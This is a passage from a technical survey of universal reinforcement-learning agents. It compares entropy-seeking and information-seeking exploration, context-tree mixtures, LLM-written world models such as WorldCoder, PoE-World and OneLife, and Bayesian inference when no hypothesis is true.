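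The Square and Shannon agents both prefer percepts to which they assigned low probability. Their expected utilities under the mixture ξ are −Σ ξ(e)² and −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e), respectively. The second is the entropy of the next percept, and both agents count as *entropy-seeking*. They can still rank actions differently, because Shannon's utility has no upper limit and Square's never exceeds 0. Suppose one action has two equally likely outcomes, and another has one outcome with probability 0.8 and twenty with probability 0.01 each. Square's expected utilities are −0.5 and −0.64, so it prefers the first action. Shannon's are 1 bit and 1.59 bits, so it prefers the second.

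Surprise is a good measure of learning if every hypothesis is deterministic. The probability ξ(e) is then the share of the weight held by hypotheses that predict e, and exact matching removes the rest. A percept with probability 1/2 removes half of the weight and gives the Shannon agent a reward of 1 bit. This agent therefore looks for experiments that split the remaining hypotheses evenly. Ten yes-or-no experiments are enough to identify the true hypothesis among 1,024 equally weighted ones, if each experiment splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

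### Surprise is information plus noise

For any hypothesis ν that gives e a positive probability,

−log₂ ξ(e) = log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)) − log₂ ν(e).

Now average both sides, weighting each percept by ν(e) and each hypothesis by w(ν). The left side becomes the entropy of the next percept, H(ξ), and the equation becomes

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)) + Σ w(ν) H(ν).

Expected surprise is the sum of two terms, expected information gain and expected noise. By Bayes' rule, ν(e)/ξ(e) is the factor by which ν's weight changes when e occurs. The first term is the average logarithm of that factor, which equals H(w) minus the expected entropy of the new weights. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) derives the same expression from the information-seeking agent's utility. In the second term, H(ν) is the entropy of the next percept according to ν alone, so the term measures the uncertainty that would remain if the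 agent knew which hypothesis was true.

Deterministic hypotheses have no noise, so H(ν) is 0 and the second term vanishes. The Shannon and information-seeking agents then agree on the expected value of every plan. With stochastic hypotheses, the Shannon agent also gets utility from the second term, which has nothing to do with learning.

### A coin and a lever

Suppose an agent can toss a coin or pull a lever. It has two hypotheses, and the coin is fair under both. The lever always produces a 0 under the first, which has weight 0.9, and always produces a 1 under the second, which has weight 0.1. Pulling the lever once shows which hypothesis is true. In the third row of the table, the agent reads the lever's outcome through a sensor that is wrong 5% of the time.

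| Action | Entropy (bits) | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Pull the lever | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Pull the lever, faulty sensor | 0.584 | 0.298 | 0.286 |

The Shannon agent tosses the coin and the information-seeking agent pulls the lever. The Square agent also tosses the coin, because a toss has an average utility of −0.5 and a pull has −0.82. Looking further ahead does not make the Shannon agent pull the lever. If it has 100 steps left, tossing the coin every time is worth 100 bits, and replacing one toss with a pull reduces the total to about 99.5. Even if the two hypotheses had equal weight, a pull would be worth only as much as a toss.

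The faulty sensor makes the lever more attractive to the Shannon agent and less informative. The information-seeking agent still pulls it, and now has a reason to pull it again. A single reading can even leave that agent less certain than before. If the faulty sensor reports a 1, the weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.32 and 0.68, and their entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.91 bits. The agent's utility for that percept is negative, although the expected utility of pulling the lever is positive. (Aslanides gives zero as the lower limit of this utility. That is correct for the first percept after a uniform prior, but not for every later one.)

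The Shannon agent has the same weights as the information-seeking agent and correctly predicts that another toss will not change them, so the problem is its objective, not its beliefs. The objective measured learning only because deterministic hypotheses leave no other source of surprise. Once the class includes stochastic hypotheses, the objective no longer measures learning, however accurately the agent scores them.

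Noise also continues after the agent has no information left to gain. In the example, the agent can expect to gain at most 0.469 bits of information in its lifetime, because that is the entropy of its initial weights. A television that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns produces 8 bits of noise at every step.

### What the agents can guarantee

According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. This means that the value of their policies approaches the highest attainable value, where value is their own utility rather than an external reward. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, no deterministic policy can achieve this for rewards in the same class. Their reward seeker has to give up reliable reward to check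 for remote possibilities, while a knowledge seeker has no separate reward to lose by exploring.

Orseau et al. define the information-seeking agent for any countable class of stochastic hypotheses and any prior. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally does not learn to do. The entropy-seeking agents have no such guarantee in stochastic environments.

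If the prior has finite entropy, the same reason applies as for the Inquisitive agent. The agent eventually runs out of information to gain, and by then the mixture's predictions are nearly correct for every plan within the agent's horizon.

The agent may still never find out which hypothesis is true. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment can refute it before then, and there is always a similar hypothesis with a later date. Such hypotheses don't make the agent's predictions over a fixed horizon worse until the date of the change is near.

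Orseau et al. also show that the information-seeking agent, unlike an asymptotically optimal reward seeker, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A place where nothing new can happen has no value to a knowledge seeker, and entering it would prevent the agent from learning anything elsewhere.

### The "hooked on noise" experiment

Aslanides tested the three agents with AIXIjs, a JavaScript program that runs approximate versions of universal agents in small grid worlds. His standard setup was a 10-by-10 maze, with 50 simulations per agent and typically 200 steps per simulation. The agents planned six steps ahead, sampled 600 futures for each decision, and used a discount factor of 0.99. He scored knowledge seekers by the share of reachable tiles they visited.

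For the noise experiment, Aslanides put a tile next to the agent's starting position that produced uniformly random percepts from a set so large that each had a lower probability than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze normally. Aslanides does not specify the hypothesis class for this run or give numerical final scores. He built the maze to trap entropy-seeking agents, so the result confirms the calculation but does not show how often such traps occur.

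A second experiment, without the special tile, is more informative on that point. The only noise came from a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. Aslanides used two models. In the *location model*, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about which tile holds the dispenser. In the *tile model*, it starts uncertain about every tile and learns about each one separately. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, with one standard deviation.

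| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

Under the location model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The entropy seekers then stay on the dispenser's tile, because each random payout still has an entropy of 0.81 bits and everything else is predictable. For the information-seeking agent, all actions are now worth 0, so it wanders at random. Aslanides attributes this agent's lead of 11 percentage points at least partly to the wandering, which takes it onto new tiles by accident. The lead is also only a little over two standard errors, with 50 runs for each agent.

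The tile model provides stronger evidence. Under this model, finding a dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles, so the information-seeking agent still has a reason to visit them, and it covers over 90% of the maze in the first 100 steps. It leads Square by more than ten standard errors. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it finds the dispenser early and leaves to explore the rest of the maze.

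Shannon's low score under the tile model may instead come from its planner, which needs to know the highest utility a percept can have. Shannon's utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides set one at 1,000 bits. A limit that is too high makes the differences between plans look tiny, so the planner spreads its samples across plans almost regardless of their value. If the limit is too low, a single improbable percept can dominate the calculation. Square avoids this problem because its utility always lies between −1 and 0. Comparing Square with the information-seeking agent is therefore the fairer test of the two kinds of objective.

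The entropy seekers also collected more reward than an approximate Bayes-optimal reward seeker with the same location model and prior. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so an agent that sought noise stayed where the reward was. If the dispenser had given reward every time, its entropy would have been 0 once the agent had found it. Aslanides could not explain why the reward seeker did so badly, since an exact version would have the highest expected reward of any agent with those beliefs. Giving its planner 2,000 samples led to a similar result. Until someone explains this, small differences in scores between these approximate agents deserve some caution.

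### When missing probability looks like knowledge

Entropy seekers can also go wrong when every hypothesis allows only one percept after each action, if the hypotheses are semimeasures that leave some probability unassigned. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives an example with two equally weighted hypotheses and an agent that cares only about the next percept. After action α, the first hypothesis produces a 0 with probability 0.1 and the second produces a 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, both produce a 0 with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability, the environment ends.

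Only α can distinguish the hypotheses. The mixture gives each of its two percepts a probability of 0.05, so its value to the Shannon agent is

−2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.432.

The value of β is −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent chooses β, even though the expected information is 0 bits for β and 0.1 bits for α. The agent treats its uncertainty about whether the environment will continue as knowledge to be gained. Counting the end of the environment as a third possible outcome would not change its choice, because the values would be about 0.57 bits for α and 1 bit for β.

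Rescaling the percept probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem. The two percepts after α then have probability 1/2 each, so α is worth 1 bit, while the single percept after β is certain, so β is worth 0. But an agent that uses the rescaled probabilities ignores the 90% chance that α ends the interaction. If the missing probability represents death, an agent with more to learn later might do better to postpone α.

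### Adding curiosity to a reward seeker

Most designers want an agent that eventually uses what it learns. BayesExp, the agent with exploration phases described earlier, combines AIXI's reward-seeking policy with an information-seeking one. At each decision, it calculates how much information the best exploratory plan would yield. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, which falls towards 0 over time, the agent follows the plan for one effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of AIXI's policy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* cites Tor Lattimore's proof that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

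The proof requires the fraction of time the agent spends exploring to approach zero. If BayesExp used entropy instead of information, one fair coin would be enough to prevent this. Each toss would have 1 bit of entropy, so once the threshold fell below 1 bit, BayesExp would keep exploring and never return to collecting rewards.

### Noise as an unknown input

Information gain depends on what the agent counts as a hypothesis. A designer can treat the small machine described earlier, which simulates the 3/4 coin from random input bits, as one stochastic hypothesis, or treat each possible input as a separate deterministic hypothesis. The choice makes no difference for Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI.

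For an information-seeking agent, the information gained from a toss depends on what counts as a hypothesis, as the decomposition implies. If the machine is one stochastic hypothesis and the agent already knows that it is the right one, another toss yields no information. If each input is a separate hypothesis, the noise term is 0 and the whole entropy of the toss, 0.81 bits, counts as information. The agent then learns something about the input at every toss, and because the input is unlimited, it watches the coin forever, as the Shannon agent does.

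The information-seeking agent therefore resists noise only if its designer groups the inputs into stochastic hypotheses and gives it utility only for learning which group is true. Learning about the input bits within a group doesn't help the agent predict, because the machine never reads those bits again.

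## Computable agents: context-tree mixtures and world models written as code

No computer can run AIXI, so implemented agents search a much smaller class of hypotheses, and their designers have used both exact-match and probabilistic scoring. A well-known early example averages over a large family of simple probabilistic models. Since 2024, several research groups have instead had a large language model write a *world model*, a program that predicts what will follow each action. Some of these agents require a program that reproduces every recorded transition, while others fit probabilities to programs that are only partly right.

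### An estimator that never reaches zero

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent encodes observations and rewards as bits and predicts them one at a time. Its basic component is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After a zeros and b ones, the estimator gives the next bit a probability of

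(a + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) of being 0, and (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) of being 1.

The added halves keep both probabilities above zero. Bayes' rule gives this formula for a coin of unknown bias, with a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1.

After five 1s, the estimator assigns a probability of 0.5/6, or about 0.083, to a 0. If the next bit is a 0, exact matching would delete the hypothesis "always 1", but the estimator only adds one to *a*, the count of 0s. The probability of another 0 rises to 1.5/7, or about 0.214, and the probability of a 1 falls from 0.917 to 0.786. If 95 more 1s follow, the probability of a 0 falls to 1.5/102, or about 0.015, so one faulty reading has little lasting effect.

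### Averaging over context trees

A single estimator ignores the order of the bits. A *prediction suffix tree* keeps a separate estimator for each context, which is made up of the most recent bits. The smallest tree has one estimator for all bits. Splitting it once gives one estimator for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1, and further splits take older bits into account.

*Context-tree weighting* (CTW) averages over every tree up to a chosen depth. At each context n above the maximum depth, it calculates

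P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1),

where KT(n) is the probability that one estimator gives to all the bits seen in context n, and n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts. At the maximum depth, P(n) is just KT(n).

For the sequence 101010101, with a maximum depth of one and the first bit used only as context, a single estimator counts four 0s and four 1s and gives them a probability of about 0.00107. If the tree splits on the previous bit, one estimator receives only 0s and the other only 1s. Each gives its four bits a probability of 0.273, and the product is 0.0748. The two trees start with equal weight, so the split tree now has 98.6% of it, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, which breaks the pattern, the split tree still has 93% of the weight.

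Averaging over the trees one by one would take time proportional to about 2^(2^D) for a maximum depth of D. The recursion gives exactly the same average in time proportional to D, because only the contexts of the latest bit change. The prior gives less weight to larger trees. The contexts include actions, but, as in AIXI, the hypotheses do not have to predict them.

An environment with fixed odds is not in this class, because every estimator keeps changing its odds. Veness and colleagues show that if some tree of allowed depth fits the environment, the total squared error in the agent's value estimates for any fixed policy still grows only logarithmically with time, so the average error per step goes to zero.

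### Results in noisy games

The agent chooses actions by simulating possible futures with its mixture. Veness and colleagues first let it learn while taking many random actions, then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps with no random actions. Four of their domains had noisy observations.

| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
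| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, opening the door that hides a tiger gives a reward of −100, and opening the door that hides gold gives +10. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door reported safe loses 6.5 on average after one report, but gains about 6.7 after two matching reports. An agent that knew these odds and listened until one side was two reports ahead would average about 1.08 per step. The learned agent averaged 1.12, which is within chance variation of that figure.

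In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best policy plays scissors until it loses to rock, then plays paper, and averages exactly 0.25. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the highest possible average against the opponent that Veness and colleagues used is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent learned to play close to optimally in both games despite the noise, although this took 5 million steps in poker.

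Veness and colleagues' agent matched or beat two earlier agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every domain where they could be compared. U-Tree splits its contexts by a statistical test and Active-LZ counts how often transitions occur, so neither relies on exact matching. The experiments therefore show that a likelihood-based mixture can handle noise, but not how much worse an exact-matching agent would have done. The results also depended on planning. When the team replaced the tree search with a simpler planner and kept the learned model, the reward in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen before it stands up, fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

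The agent's main limitation is its class of hypotheses. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because a suitable tree would be too large to learn. Short programs can express many rules that would need an enormous tree, which is one reason to look for world models written as code.

### Programs that must reproduce every transition

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) use exact matching in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. Their agent records the state, action, reward and next state at every step, and whether the episode ended. It asks GPT-4 for a Python program that predicts every recorded transition and reward correctly. The program must also be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some plan leads to a positive reward. This is a weaker form of optimism than Sunehag and Hutter's, because any positive reward is enough.

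When a program fails, WorldCoder sends it back to the LLM to correct, with examples of the transitions it got wrong. In choosing which program to revise, the search favors those that reproduce more of the recorded transitions, and also gives some priority to those it has rarely revised. A program that matches 95 of 100 transitions therefore counts as more promising than one that matches 60, though both fail the test and would have zero weight in Solomonoff induction.

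Tang and colleagues prove that if the class contains the true environment, an agent with a perfect planner reaches a reward within

D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could be the only one that some program gets wrong. For the panel of 20 switches described earlier, K is 20, the same as the limit on contradictions that Sunehag and Hutter obtained by counting laws.

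All three test environments are deterministic. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions, for about $15 in LLM use. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, an agent that uses an LLM to choose each action directly, solved only 15% of basic levels. GPT-4's training data probably included Sokoban, so Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned those too.

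In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent's program grew to more than 250 lines. The agent typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to earn its first reward, and without the optimism requirement it earned none. Both versions used exact matching, so the comparison isolates the effect of optimism.

WorldCoder's programs compute the next state only from the current state and action. If the same action in the same state has two different results, no such program can reproduce both, and the agent will keep trying to repair its program. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this restriction to deterministic worlds and suggest that probabilistic programs could remove it.

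### Products of small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones, which they call experts. One expert might predict the player's speed on a ladder and leave everything else open. For each attribute of each object, the model multiplies the experts' probabilities:

p(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ · p₂(v)^θ₂ · …

Here v is a possible value of the attribute and θᵢ is the weight of expert i. This product combines partial hypotheses into a single model, which a mixture does not do.

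The LLM writes deterministic code. PoE-World turns each prediction into a distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else, so one mistake cannot reduce the likelihood to zero. It chooses the weights that make the observed transitions most probable, with a penalty on large weights.

For example, suppose an expert gives its prediction a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01. A weight of θ turns the odds of 99 to 1 into 99^θ to 1. If the expert is right 90% of the time and nothing else predicts this attribute, the best odds are 9 to 1, so θ is about 0.48 (ignoring the penalty). If it is right only half the time, θ is 0. PoE-World deletes experts whose weight falls below 0.01, which resembles threshold exclusion, although θ is not a posterior weight. As new observations arrive, the LLM writes more experts and the system refits the weights.

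Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on the Atari games Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge* and on rearranged versions of both. Each model started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. The table gives the final difference in points for Pong and the score for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reaching a key is worth 100 points. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that does not use a world model.

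| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | *Montezuma* | Altered *Montezuma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost at Pong, but by less than WorldCoder did. Its scores of 100 on *Montezuma's Revenge* overstate its reliability, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each world model and treated the repeated runs as part of training. Individually, 5 of 9 attempts succeeded on the original game and 4 of 9 on the altered version.

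WorldCoder and PoE-World used the same planner and the same $20 budget for LLM calls, so neither explains the difference in scores. But their programs differed in more than the scoring rule. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, WorldCoder wrote a single program of fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's experts totalled over 4,000 lines. Even on the training demonstration, WorldCoder's program predicted only 75% of the moving objects' attributes correctly, against 93% for PoE-World. The program therefore never passed WorldCoder's exact-match test, but the agent had to plan with it anyway. Piriyakulkij and colleagues attribute the difference in scores more to PoE-World's division into small programs than to its use of probabilities, and they consider a single program for an Atari game intractable.

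The PoE-World paper expresses doubt that an agent could learn a program that simulates Atari perfectly. Much of the uncertainty in PoE-World's predictions therefore comes from what its experts leave out, and would remain even if the game were deterministic.

PoE-World uses exact rules only as hard constraints, which rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet sink into a conveyor belt. It learns these constraints and removes any that contradict the observations. Across the two versions of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent succeeded in 9 of 18 attempts with the constraints and 4 of 18 without them, while the accuracy of its next predictions hardly changed. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, giving impossible scenes zero probability can help a planner by stopping a small error from growing over a long simulation.

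### Learning a random world in one episode

Many events in Crafter, a survival game with crafting and combat, are random. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents Crafter-OO, a version that lets an agent read the full state as structured data. The paper's system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without rewards. An LLM explores the game, and for each attribute that changes, an LLM writes a small *law* with a condition and an effect. For example, a law might apply only when a zombie is present and give probabilities for its next position.

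OneLife combines the laws by a weighted product, as PoE-World does, and chooses the weights that make the episode most probable. It relies on this fitting to push the weights of wrong laws towards zero, rather than sending those laws back for repair. Only laws whose conditions hold at a given step take part in the prediction, so a zombie's movement does not affect the weight of a law about crafting.

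Khan and colleagues tested whether a model gave the true next state a higher probability than six to ten altered states that broke the game's rules. They also counted the edits needed to turn a state generated by the model into the true one. They averaged the results over ten trials.

| Method | True state ranked first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
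| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

WorldCoder's predicted states were much closer to the truth than random ones, but it never ranked the true state first, probably because a state in Crafter-OO can have over 100 attributes. If a deterministic program gets one of them wrong, it gives the true state a probability of 0, the same probability it gives the impossible alternatives.

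The last three rows show the effect of fitting the weights, because they use the same exploration and source of laws. OneLife's fitting raised the share of true states ranked first from 13.0% to 18.7%, but did not reduce the number of edits. PoE-World's fitting did worse than no fitting, so a likelihood objective does not guarantee an improvement. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to irrelevant experts, which still contribute uniform predictions in PoE-World. Even the best model ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time.

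The model was good enough for some simple planning. In all three scenarios tested, such as making a sword before fighting two zombies, simulating two plans with OneLife's laws correctly identified the better one, though random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Exact tests in 2026

Some agents still use exact tests. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an LLM agent maintains a Python model of each game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent is instructed to check the model against previous observations after every edit. If a check fails, it can revise the code without using any moves in the game.

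*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) starts from rules already stated symbolically and accepts a program that reproduces them exactly. Across three worlds with known rules, the accepted programs were right in all 24 test runs of 20 steps each, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 86%. The programs are exact only relative to the stated rules, so any remaining error comes from the statement of the rules or from perception, such as a faulty sensor.

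Passing a test on past transitions also does not guarantee good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that accuracy on randomly generated play does not establish that a board-game program written by an LLM is good enough to plan with. One reason is that random play can miss rare rules. A rule that applies in one of every 1,000 random transitions has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,000, but a planner that looks for winning moves may encounter that rule far more often. Likelihood scoring on the same sample would have the same weakness, because neither it nor exact matching can penalise a program for errors in situations missing from the data.

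### What each rule costs in practice

| System | Scoring rule | What happens after an error | Test worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Likelihood, averaged over trees | Counts and weights change | Some noisy |
| WorldCoder | Every transition must match | LLM repairs the program | Deterministic |
| PoE-World | Likelihood, plus hard constraints | New experts, new weights, deletion below 0.01 | Atari games |
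| OneLife | Likelihood | Weights change | Random |

A mismatch shows the LLM which part of the program to fix. If the program predicts that a key opens a door and the door stays shut, the fault lies in the few lines that handle keys and doors. The search can also stop as soon as the program matches every observation exactly.

Likelihood has no such stopping point, because even a perfect model of a noisy sensor has some loss. A model of a reliable sensor that lacks one rule could have the same loss, and the designer could tell the two cases apart only by finding a better model. The designer must also choose how much probability to leave for unexpected values, list the values each attribute can take, and fit a weight for every program.

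In return, likelihood gives credit for partly correct predictions. A program that gets each of 100 attributes right 99% of the time, independently, reproduces the whole state only 37% of the time. An exact test rejects it along with programs that have no predictive value, although it may be good enough for many plans. Building a model from small programs recovers some of exact matching's advantage in locating errors. If a model like OneLife's gives a zombie's actual move a very low probability, the error must be in the few laws that apply to zombies.

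None of these experiments compares exact matching with likelihood while keeping everything else the same. WorldCoder performs worse than PoE-World and OneLife, but it is also the only one of the three that relies on a single large program. A cleaner test could use two versions of OneLife, one that deletes each law at its first wrong prediction and one that fits weights to the laws. Both would use the same exploration and planner and run in Crafter-OO with and without its randomness. If the division into small programs accounts for most of the advantage over WorldCoder, the two versions should perform about equally well in the deterministic game.

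## Learning when no hypothesis is true

Most guarantees for universal agents assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Outside mathematics this is rarely plausible. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that they have never seen a statistical model that contained the whole truth about its subject, and that none in social science has come close. A learner whose hypotheses are all false still has to predict and act, and its scoring rule determines which of them it relies on.

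If every hypothesis on a finite deterministic list eventually fails to match the true sequence, exact matching removes them all, and the designer at least learns that they were all false. A universal class always contains hypotheses that match the data so far, but these have been tested only against the data used to select them, and some may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

### The closest hypothesis wins

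Under probabilistic scoring, the weight usually gathers on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If μ is the true source and ν a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(e) · ln(μ(e)/ν(e)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations e. It is the average extra logarithmic loss per observation from predicting with ν instead of μ, in units of the natural logarithm, called nats. It is 0 only if ν gives the same probabilities as μ, and infinite if ν gives probability 0 to something that can happen. Every deterministic hypothesis is therefore infinitely far from a random source, so the divergence cannot rank deterministic hypotheses against each other.

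Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the only two candidates are coins that give 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.6. Their divergences are

½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223 and ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

The log odds move towards the 0.6 coin by an average of 0.203 nats per flip. After 50 flips with 25 ones, a learner that started with equal weights favours the 0.6 coin over the 0.2 coin by about 25,000 to 1, although the 0.6 coin is also false. A threshold rule with z = 0.001 would delete the 0.2 coin after about 34 flips and keep the 0.6 coin.

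Gelman and Shalizi describe the general result that, under fairly mild conditions, every hypothesis that isn't among the closest to the truth loses weight exponentially. The rate is the difference between its divergence from the truth and that of the closest hypothesis. If several hypotheses tie for closest, the weight can move back and forth between them forever.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate such a tie with a fair coin and two candidate probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. The candidates are equally wrong, but random variation still gives one of them a large lead. After 100 flips, the odds favour one candidate by at least a million to one in more than a third of cases. When one candidate is closer to the truth, misspecification makes it take longer to pull ahead. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.8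 candidate has about a 10% chance of not being ahead after 50 flips. This would be thousands of times less likely if the true probability were 0.8.

The hypothesis closest to the truth can lead to worse decisions than one farther away. In the first example, suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.55 or bet on a 1 for a reward of 1. Once the 0.6 coin has nearly all the weight, the agent values the bet at about 0.6 and keeps betting. The bet yields only 0.5 on average, so the agent forever gets 0.05 less per step than it would from the sure reward. The 0.2 coin is nearly eleven times as far from the truth, but an agent that believed in it would correctly take the sure reward.

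### Checking the whole class

Posterior weights measure only how well hypotheses fit relative to each other, so they don't show whether every candidate is poor. After 1,000 flips with 500 ones, the 0.6 coin has practically all the weight, even though a fair coin, which is not in the class, would have made the same flips more than 700 million times as probable. The likelihood alone doesn't show whether a hypothesis fits well either, because a fair coin gives every sequence of 1,000 flips the same tiny probability, including one that alternates perfectly between 0 and 1.

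A *posterior predictive check* instead tests whether the fitted model would typically produce data like those observed, without needing a better hypothesis for comparison. The statistician draws a hypothesis according to the posterior weights, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size, and calculates a summary, such as the number of ones. Repeating this many times shows which values of the summary are normal under the model. The 0.6 coin gives about 600 ones in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 15. The observed 500 is more than six standard deviations too low, so the model fails the check.

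The choice of summary matters. A sequence of 100 symbols that alternates between 0 and 1 has 50 ones, the average for a fair coin. But it changes symbol 99 times, whereas a fair coin would give about 50 changes, with a standard deviation of 5.

A model can also pass because the check was too weak. After 50 flips with 25 ones, the 0.6 coin passes, since it gives 25 or fewer ones about 10% of the time. A test that rejects the 0.6 coin at 23 ones or fewer would detect a fair coin only about a third of the time. This test lacks *severity*, a term Gelman and Shalizi take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way.

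*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) uses the term "falsificationist Bayesianism" for the view that testing and replacing models is at least as important to good Bayesian practice as reweighting them. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would not make checks unnecessary, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Even a reasonable guess at this probability could change the posterior substantially.

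In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, a model of American voting let each state lean towards one party but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted model showed that the assumption about income was wrong. A larger model, in which the effect of income varied by state, showed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the posterior probability of either model. When they later tried to include ethnic groups, they found more errors and expanded the model again.

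Some statisticians object that posterior predictive checks often miss real errors, partly because they use the same data that fitted the model. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the dispute, but point out that both sides want a way to reject a model without a specific alternative. Their example is Newtonian physics around 1900, which clearly had serious problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. The argument is convincing for a learner that can write new hypotheses, as WorldCoder does when its program fails. A learner with a fixed class of hypotheses can only report that the check failed.

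### How averaging can go wrong

Even if the class contains a good approximation, Bayesian averaging may take a very long time to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) demonstrate this with linear regression.

In the simplest experiment, each data point is a pair of numbers, X and Y, generated by flipping a fair coin. On heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is normally distributed noise around 0. On tails, X and Y are both exactly 0. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with the false assumption that the noise has the same variance at every X. After 100 points, the Bayesian average of the curves fits the noise and predicts new points badly, even though the best curve, the flat line Y = 0, is in the class and about half of the points lie exactly on it.

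The main experiment replaces the powers of X with 50 separate variables, of which only four affect Y. Half of the points again have every variable and Y equal to 0. The best hypothesis in the class has an average squared error of 0.025. Grünwald and van Ommen report that standard Bayesian averaging had about three times that error, averaged over the steps so far, until the sample reached 100 points. The posterior also favoured hypotheses with far too many variables. With 100 variables instead of 50, Bayesian averaging took much longer to recover. When the noise really had the same variance everywhere, it did very well, and the extra variables made no noticeable difference.

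This is consistent with the dominance bound, which limits the mixture's excess logarithmic loss whether or not any hypothesis is true. The mixture's logarithmic loss was excellent, and for much of the run it was even lower than that of the best single hypothesis. The overfitted curves nearly agree at X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture predicts little spread at 0 and more spread at other values of X, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. For a point exactly at 0, each halving of the predicted standard deviation doubles the probability density and reduces the loss by 0.69 nats. These points lower the mixture's loss so much that curves with poor predictions elsewhere keep their weight.

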